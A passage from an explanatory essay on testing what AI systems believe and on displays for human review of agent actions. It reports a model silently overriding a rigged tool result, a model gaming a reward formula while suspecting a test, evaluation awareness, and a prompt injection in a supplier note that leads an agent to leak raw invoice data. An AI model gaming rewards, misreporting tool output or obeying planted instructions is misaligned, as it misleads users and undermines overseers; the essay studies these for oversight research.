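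Editing the input also can't show which belief connected the input to the decision. The notes might have made the agent more confident that the database was a test copy, or they might have led it to believe that it could delete large databases without asking. Removing the notes would reduce deletions in both cases.

### Editing the internal state

Researchers can test an internal belief more directly by changing the model's activations during a run. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their standard for such tests. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have made no difference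 if the model had not been using the Texas feature.

*Activation patching* is a common form of this test. An engineer runs the model on two prompts that differ in one fact and saves the activations from the original. During the run on the changed prompt, the engineer replaces one activation with the saved one and measures how far the output moves back:

recovery = (patched score − changed score) / (original score − changed score)

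The score measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer. A recovery of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) applied this to GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. In each prompt, one of two named people gave something away, and the model had to complete the sentence with the other person's name. Replacing the output of a single component in the tenth of the model's 12 layers gave a recovery of 1.02, so that component carried almost everything that distinguished the two prompts.

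Munigety also trained a sparse autoencoder and found features that activated strongly for one name and hardly at all for others. Removing one of these features weakened the model's preference for the matching name, so the model was using it. But when he removed fifteen of them at once, the model still answered 98% of the test prompts correctly. The features most exclusively tied to one name tended to have less effect on the answer. When he changed the wording of the prompts or used new names, many features still activated at the right moments but affected the answer much less.

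One researcher's experiments on a small model show that a model may have several routes to a decision, only one of which uses a clear internal signal for a belief, and that a monitor can keep detecting that signal when it no longer affects the decision. The experiments can't establish how often this happens in current systems.

A large enough internal edit can put the model into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour may then change for reasons unrelated to the belief. Engineers should therefore compare the edit's effect with that of a random change of the same size.

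### A tool that returned 492

In tests before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one case with an NLA. A user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

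The output was consistent with several explanations. The model might have overlooked the tool's result, noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so, or intended to mislead the user about what the tool returned.

According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to this stored answer when it replied. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

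They checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. Both features contributed to the model's answer, but the one for its own figure, ending in 91, contributed more.

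Both numbers were therefore present, and the model seems to have treated its own as correct. There is good evidence that the answer depended on the earlier calculation, although an attribution graph only estimates this dependence and doesn't test it with an actual edit. Two further tests would strengthen the evidence. An engineer could suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model reports 492. An engineer could also set a problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool, and the model should then report whatever the tool returns.

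The graph confirms the stored answer, but it doesn't confirm that the model had no intention to deceive. The evidence for that second claim is where certain words appeared in the NLA descriptions. The model's own figure was right in this case, but an agent that similarly favored its assumptions over a correct list of database connections could delete live data, and the log would still contain the correct list.

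### Editing a belief in words

An NLA also lets researchers edit an internal state by rewriting its description. The reconstructor, AR, turns both the original and the edited description into activations, and the difference between them gives the direction of the edit:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's activation, the bars stand for length, and α sets the strength of the edit.

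Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyming couplet. Opus 4.6 had read a first line about a man grabbing a carrot, and the NLA description at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the upcoming rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting pattern at that one token. The edit worked about half the time. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but some of its new lines were garbled.

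This is fairly good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme at the line break. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to write that word anywhere.

In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model knew even numbers would earn a reward and suspected a test.

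The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of the formula and added the resulting pattern to the model's activations there. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit, and all its answers were still numbers. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, it can't have worked simply by promoting a word in the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld draw a weaker conclusion, because the added pattern carries the meaning of the edit and the model may respond to it much as it would to a new line in its prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. In that case, the experiment would show that the edited state affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The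 behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld have a more general objection to NLAs. They divide a description into a part that *identifies* an activation and a part that *characterises* what the activation does. In their example, a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the two words, so a false account of what the model is doing could score almost as well as a true one.

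For the database agent, a description might read "database names ending in 'test'; the agent has decided the data are disposable". A good reconstruction supports the first half but may provide no evidence for the second, which is the half that matters for oversight.

The objection also applies to the measurements of evaluation awareness. When researchers made prompts more realistic, measured awareness tended to fall. This is what we would expect if the NLA detects a belief in being tested, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same drop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful requests, which can resemble safety tests, and measured low awareness. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation, but those conversations may still have looked less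 artificial to the model than the tests did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is least useful where people most need the tool. Researchers can confirm a planned rhyme, but they have no known answer to check against when the description concerns hidden objectives or strategic deception in a real model.

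They propose a partial remedy, in which an engineer edits only the characterising clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructed activations barely differ, the reconstruction doesn't support the clause, and the engineer should mark it as unverified. If they do differ, the engineer adds the difference to the model's activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the clause predicts. In the database description, the engineer might change "disposable" to "needed" and count deletions. A fall in deletions would be evidence that this state affects the decision, though there would be the same doubt about what to call the state as in the reward experiment.

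### Predicting which changes matter

If a tool explains a decision, it should help someone predict what would change that decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this on behaviour that models show in ordinary use. Their software, CHIVE, finds surprising behaviour and investigates it in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
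2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same throughout the investigation.
3. An agent running on Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
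4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported cases.

In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with the function randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, and in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". It had relied on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic.

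The researchers turned each investigation into up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out edits with results in between. The labels therefore come from what the model did rather than from anyone's explanation. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

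For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims with only a vague mechanism and balanced the numbers of true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then dropped claims whose result did not recur in a second run and claims whose edit had changed several things at once, which left 1,294.

A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one tool (an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder) up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

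Each score below is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

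No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers also found no gain with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. The result is more credible because Karvonen led earlier work on activation oracles and his three co-authors helped develop NLAs.

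The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, and a judge model found an explicit statement of the causal link for only 3 (0.6%). Weaker hints of the link were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

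The descriptions could also mislead. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with the name on its own and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

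With an NLA, Opus was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. A reviewer who made the same mistake might dismiss the note that caused a deletion.

### Why the tools help with altered models

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors investigate models that researchers had deliberately altered. Agents with an NLA, for example, more often discovered what a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned about reward models. Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the cause in the altered models came from training and was absent from the prompt, so it stood out. To find a model's secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the reply begins but appear nowhere in the conversation.

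The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which also contains much else. A list of active concepts does little to help the auditor find out which part mattered. An NLA might well reveal a belief that the database agent learned in fine-tuning, such as that everything on a certain server is disposable. But if the agent had misread one line of a long log, editing that line would be a better test.

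Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a stand-in for the real use of these tools, because anyone who could run the target model could simply make the edit. The tools matter most when no clean edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Poor results on the easier task suggest that the tools would also do poorly in such cases, but do not prove it.

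All three tools also read activations, but the causal link may be visible only in the model's weights or in the connections between its parts. Or the activations may contain the link in a form that better tools could report. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score.

Asking a capable model for possible causes of a behaviour is an easy first step, and it can produce the same hypotheses as an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues tested this because NLAs are often defended as a source of hypotheses nobody would have thought of. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five likely causes of each. For every behaviour, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the ignored tool result, it was the first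 guess every time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.5 put the faulty training data first in only three of ten attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

The researchers also used the data from these investigations to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict on a moral question. Afterwards, it recognised 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the others.

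Training a different model on the same data about the target's behaviour worked just as well in a related test, so the improvement probably came from learning how the target behaves, not from access to its internal state. An overseer could use a separate model as the predictor without relying on the agent's account of itself.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited records of past behaviour may not determine what a system believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for systems that choose the action with the best expected result according to their world model. Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for ordinary patients, two in five of whom have good blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it for patients on another drug that gives them all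 good blood pressure.

| Patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either world model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, world model 1 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, world model 2 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Both world models fit everything observed so far, including how results vary with blood pressure. They differ only on how each treatment would affect patients after the drug has corrected their poor blood pressure, and no such patients have appeared yet. An AI with world model 1 would choose B for the new patients and one with world model 2 would choose A, but an observer can't tell which AI the hospital has.

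A thousand correct deletions on test servers may therefore not show an overseer how an agent would treat a server that runs a live shop. Some of the paper's results are stronger. If an observer knows that some part of the environment will change, but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't establish whether a system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that changing someone's group would not change the outcome.

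One good reply is that behaviour does narrow down what the AI could believe. In the example, the AI must believe that B's success rate with the second drug is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than A's. Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from more environments can narrow such ranges, sometimes enough to rule out a dangerous action.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. It also gives a method for extracting an approximate version of that model from the agent's choices. The extracted version becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or achieves more complex goals.

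The two results are compatible because the proof about general agents assumes much more varied evidence. An overseer who can give an agent many tasks on a copy of a server may learn a good deal about its world model, but one who has only the log of a single kind of job will learn far less. A weak agent may also have no accurate model to extract.

### Reporters that repeat human beliefs

Reading the internal state avoids relying on behaviour alone, but someone has to train the tool that reads it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a model that predicts what security cameras will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, and the prediction model may represent the tampering even though the footage doesn't show it. The problem is how to train the model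 to report what it represents.

The obvious method is to train a *reporter* on questions that people can answer. This could produce a reporter that describes what the model knows, or one that predicts what a person looking at the footage would believe. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right, so, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, error-free training answers don't favor the truthful reporter over the one that imitates people. If some training answers contain human mistakes, the imitator scores better.

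Suppose administrators train a reporter by labelling databases "unused" when the log shows no connections. A monthly accounting program reads the nightly backup of one database without connecting to the database itself. The agent has seen the program's settings and represents the database as needed. The reporter may still answer "unused", because it has learned to predict what an administrator would conclude from the log.

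*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It presents many possible approaches but treats the problem as open.

One response is to train the reporter without human answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's verbalizer may be honest even when the target model is not, because it is rewarded for how well it encodes the activation. This removes the direct incentive to please a questioner. But the verbalizer first learned to write from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, so it may have kept some of that model's assumptions. Even a complete encoding can mischaracterise what the activation does.

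Labels based on behaviour are a more promising source of training data, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest using theirs to train better tools. A reporter that just repeated what people expect would be penalised whenever the model behaved differently. But these labels exist only where someone can run the experiment.

Engineers can also build test cases in which they know the truth but the usual evidence is misleading, such as a needed database with an empty connection log. If the agent treats the database as needed but the reporter answers "unused", the reporter has failed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the reporter may have learned to recognise this kind of trick, and because nobody can build test cases about facts that no human can check.

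### A sequence of tests

A reviewer who can run the model again should begin by editing the input, because this directly tests what the decision depends on, and the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study added nothing beyond what reading the conversation showed. An investigation of 10 to 15 edits cost only about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models, excluding the cost of running the target model.

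| Test, in order | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find the information in the exact context | The system could have known it | Whether the system used it |
| Rerun the unchanged context 30 times | The action is typical of this system in this situation | Why the system chose it |
| Edit the input, one item at a time and in combination, with an irrelevant edit for comparison | The decision depended on that input in this context | Which belief linked the two |
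| Read the activations with a tool tested on known cases | The information was probably present | Whether the system treated it as true |
| Add contrary evidence, and set other tasks that need the same belief | The system probably treated it as true | Whether this decision depended on it |
| Edit the internal state, with a random edit for comparison | That state affects the decision | Whether "belief" is the right name for it |
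| Write down predictions for new cases, then run them | The explanation holds for similar cases | How the system behaves in very different ones |

Customers of a hosted model can run every test except the two that need its activations, as long as the provider still offers the same version. Input edits to the agent's notes would justify writing that "the agent would probably not have deleted the database without its notes from earlier jobs". A reviewer would also need evidence from the belief tests and the internal edits to write that the agent deleted the database because it believed the data were unused. If the only evidence is an NLA description, the report should call the belief a possible cause and name the edit that would test it.

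## Showing the beliefs to a human reviewer before the action

Tests of this kind can take dozens of runs, but a reviewer who has to approve a live command may have two minutes. The agent's context alone might be 10,000 tokens long, which would take about half an hour to read, so someone has to choose which of the agent's beliefs to show. A belief is worth showing if a plausible change in it would change which action is right.

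### Choosing the belief

Take the first database agent just after it has read the name ending in "test". Suppose that deleting an unused test copy gains 1, for the freed disk space, and that deleting a live database loses 500. Leaving the database alone gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that it is a test copy, the expected value of deleting it is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 500

The expected value of deleting is positive only if p is above 500/501, or about 99.8%. The agent's estimate of p is 97.8%, which makes the expected value about −9.9, so it should not delete. The agent's rule was to delete above 80%, which would be right only if losing live data were just four times as bad as freeing the space is good.

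The reviewer needs to see the AI's belief that the database is an unused test copy, because the right action depends on it. Deletion would become the better choice only if new evidence raised the odds that it is a test copy from 45:1 to more than 500:1. Such evidence would have to be over eleven times as likely to appear for a test copy as for a live database. Confirmation from the administrator who created the copy might be strong enough, but a second file with "test" in its name would not be.

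A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. If the system is 97.8% confident that the data isn't live, deleting it is a mistake whenever losing live data is more than 45 times as bad as freeing the space is good, so the operator doesn't need to know whether it is 100 or 500 times as bad.

The reviewer doesn't need to see most of the agent's other beliefs. If the database takes up 300 GB rather than 410 GB, deleting it gains a little less, but the right action is the same. A backup would matter more, since it might cut the loss from 500 to 5, making deletion worthwhile at any probability above about 83%. But ordinary software can look for a backup and report the result as a fact, so the reviewer has only one belief to judge.

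The operator should set the gains and losses, because an agent that undervalues live data might leave out the belief that matters most. A language-model agent has no list of beliefs to choose from. The operator can instead ask a second model which claims would make the command harmful if they were false, though it may miss some.

### What the reviewer needs with it

A claim and a percentage give the reviewer little to check. This invented display for the database agent adds the rest:

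| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete "orders_test", 410 GB. No backup exists, so nobody can undo this |
| Belief it depends on | This is an unused test copy |
| Evidence | The name ends in "test"; 18 of 20 large databases on earlier jobs were unused test copies |
| Source and age | Name: read from the server one minute ago. Earlier jobs: the agent's own notes, five weeks old |
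| Confidence | 97.8%; deletion needs 99.8% |
| Leading alternative | A live database, 2.2% |
| What would change the action | Approve if the database's owner confirms it is unused. Refuse if the log shows a recent connection |

The confidence row should include both figures, because 97.8% looks reassuring on its own. The last row is probably the most useful, because it gives the reviewer something specific to look up. In this case, the log has a connection from an hour ago, which lowers the probability to 90% and the expected value of deleting to about −49. The software should take the sources and dates from its own records, because the agent could misreport them.

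Approval prompts in everyday use show much less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners' permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

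### Approving every action, a plan or only some actions

Requiring a person to approve every action prevents the agent from acting without consent, but the number of prompts soon becomes a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, and some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, so software should not treat a run of approvals as a sign of growing trust.

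A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

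Approving a plan takes fewer decisions than approving each action, but the agent writes the plan before it has seen most of the evidence. A reviewer might reasonably approve "delete unused test copies", and the agent might only later come to believe that orders_test is one. Experienced developers nevertheless treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A safer plan would include a condition that ordinary software can check before each deletion, such as "delete a database only if it has had no connections for 30 days".

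In the third design, a person reviews only actions above some threshold of risk or doubt. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, uses a simple version. By default, its agents can read logs and work within the user's project without asking. They must always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

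A threshold can also combine risk and doubt. The software asks a person when

(1 − p) × loss > cost of a review

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 0.1. The database agent then has to ask, because its doubt of 0.022 multiplied by a loss of 500 gives an expected loss of about 11. With the same doubt, it would not have to ask about a temporary file, where the loss is 2 and the expected loss is about 0.04. But an agent that was wrongly 99.99% sure about the database would calculate an expected loss of only 0.05 and would not ask, so actions that nobody can undo should go to a reviewer whatever the expected loss.

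*Let the Agent Do It?* distinguishes refusing an action from ruling out a whole way of solving the problem, and the reviewer needs to be able to do both, whichever design the operator chooses. Otherwise, an agent that may not delete orders_test might empty it table by table.

### Reviewer hours

If review takes two minutes per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about 33 hours of review each day. That would take six people if each can review carefully for six hours a day. The table compares this with the other designs, assuming that one plan covers 20 actions and that 2% of actions exceed the threshold.

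| What a person approves | Reviews per day | Minutes each | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 2 | 33 hours |
| Plans | 50 | 5 | 4 hours |
| Actions above the threshold | 20 | 10 | 3 hours |

With the threshold, reviewers spend five times as long on each risky action but only a tenth of the total time. Nobody looks at the other 980 actions beforehand, so the operator should also check a random sample of them.

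Being able to intervene at any moment is a poor substitute for scheduled checks. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said that being able to take control left them unsure when to look. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The paper models when an agent should stop for confirmation, based on the agent's accuracy and the time a person would need to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work.

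Some decisions happen too fast for a person to review them first. In the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash, even a reviewer with a better display than the operator's tablet could not have approved each change of path. Fraud models may score thousands of payments a second.

In these cases, the operator can sometimes delay the action. Holding a suspicious payment for an hour usually does little harm, and a car can wait after a collision, as Koopman recommends. Where delay is impossible, people have to review the system's assumptions before it goes into service. Uber's engineers had no time to correct the car's beliefs that evening, but they could have questioned the crosswalk rule months earlier.

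### A dashboard of what a chatbot infers about its user

A display can also show beliefs read from the model's activations. The Insight and Interaction Lab at Harvard built one called TalkTuner, which shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the idea to an exchange the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas had with ChatGPT. She asked in Portuguese what to wear to a work event, and it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man until she suggested a dress. She and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered what else a chatbot assumes about its users.

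*Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the project page by Yida Chen, describes how the team fitted linear probes to the activations of LLaMa2Chat, an open model from Meta, to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. After each turn, the dashboard updates the probes' confidence in each category. Users can also change a reading. The software then adds a matching pattern to the activations, and the chatbot answers again. When the team strengthened "upper class" in this way, the model recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

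The probes that read the activations most accurately were not the best at changing the answers, so the team trained a second set to do that. A dashboard can therefore give an accurate reading without showing the pattern that most affects the answer.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns, its readings of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Eleven participants said they would like to use the dashboard again, and seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. It also helped participants notice stereotyped behaviour, such as less detailed answers for women than for men, and noticing this often lowered their trust in the chatbot. Some pointed out that a poorer user could feel uncomfortable having to mark their own status as low.

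Users can easily check these beliefs because they know their own age and education. But about one reading in five was wrong, and a user who sees a wrong reading can't tell whether the chatbot held a false belief or the probe misread a correct one. The study's published highlights cover the readings' accuracy and users' opinions, which don't establish that the dashboard helped anyone catch a bad answer.

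The lab has since presented the project more widely, including at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Weaver's account, published that December, workshop participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that models might start to hide their biases under scrutiny. Weaver also lists race among the displayed attributes, but the project page does not. The public page has a demonstration video but no working chatbot.

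Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that such dashboards should also show how a system models itself and, where possible, the world. A database administrator would need to see the system's model of the world, which is harder to show because the relevant claim changes from one command to the next. TalkTuner can use the same four probes for every user because its attributes are fixed.

### PatchLens

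*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people without AI training inspect a model for themselves, whereas TalkTuner gave its users finished readings. Its browser tool runs the logit lens and shows the results in a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Users can also do activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. In the main example, the model completes a sentence about the Colosseum's location with "Rome". After the user drags in a cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it completes the sentence with "Paris".

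In the study, 32 non-experts used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive lesson on how language models are built. On average, the PatchLens group then answered 7.44 of 13 questions correctly and the other group answered 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the comparison is inconclusive. PatchLens encouraged people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. PatchLens users also found the work somewhat less mentally demanding.

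The PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly than the other group (57% versus 67%) but rated its own understanding slightly higher, which is a warning for oversight. Lincroft and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically, but it fits earlier findings they cite, in which both practitioners and ordinary users read too much into interpretability tools.

Lincroft and colleagues did not measure whether anyone could use PatchLens to catch an error. Participants had no agent action to approve, and they took the knowledge test only after using the tool, so the scores can't be used to tell how much they learned. The researchers also did not test whether participants remembered the material later or could apply it to an ordinary chatbot. A reviewer with two minutes is probably better off with a short reading that a specialist has already tested than with the tool.

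### Whether displays help people catch errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of showing an agent's assumptions. Its three studies, with 12 people each, used Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. In the first, participants used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries, and they often missed small errors. On one task, calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

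The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Participants found the most errors with a summary of the task's specifications and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. For the third, the researchers built a new display that stated the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report its effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

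- Participants found errors faster (−0.65).
- Their accuracy barely changed (0.18).
- When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, who were checking finished answers rather than approving actions. The last result is still worrying for anyone who plans to show beliefs to reviewers. People who accepted wrong answers often justified this by calling the agent's process "reasonable", and an assumption may look reasonable simply because it is clearly stated.

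Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The fourth display used the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one sentence, such as that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and linked it to the recorded events. Volunteers still had to judge whether this broke the user's instructions.

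| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

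Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the same facts cut unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the adjusted 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so the true effect could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

Real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe actions than these volunteers did. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are unsafe. If reviewers performed as the volunteers did with the best display, they would stop about 8 of the 10 but also refuse about 140 harmless actions. They would probably become less suspicious after hundreds of harmless requests, and so refuse fewer harmless actions but approve more unsafe ones.

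The two teams' results on confidence conflict. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with Hossain and colleagues' consequence display than with the log, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' assumptions display made people more confident when they were wrong. The links to recorded events may explain the difference, since they let reviewers check the statement, but the tasks also differed and both studies were small. Neither study gives firm evidence that arranging the same information better makes people more accurate.

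People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. A display that names the relevant check, such as looking for recent connections, would help the first group but not the second.

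### Remedies for over-reliance

Seeing a model's answer can sway people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw the model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose well above the baseline on the 46 questions the model had got right, but did not meaningfully improve on the other 76, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The researchers did not find this imbalance when participants instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

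An operator could do something similar by asking the administrator "Which programs have used this database in the last month?" before showing the agent's conclusion. This takes longer, so it suits the few actions above the threshold. It also requires a reviewer who can find out the answer independently.

Evidence on how to word displays is mixed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research in which expressing uncertainty reduced over-reliance, and other work in which people made better decisions after learning what would have changed the AI's output. It also cites a warning that biases and superficial features lead people to misread explanations. The first two findings support showing the AI's confidence and what would change its action, but an operator should test the display on its own reviewers.

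Studies of whether training helps people judge AI output also conflict. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. They also cite a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses. The workshop may have worked better because it was longer or more practical, but two studies are too few to tell.

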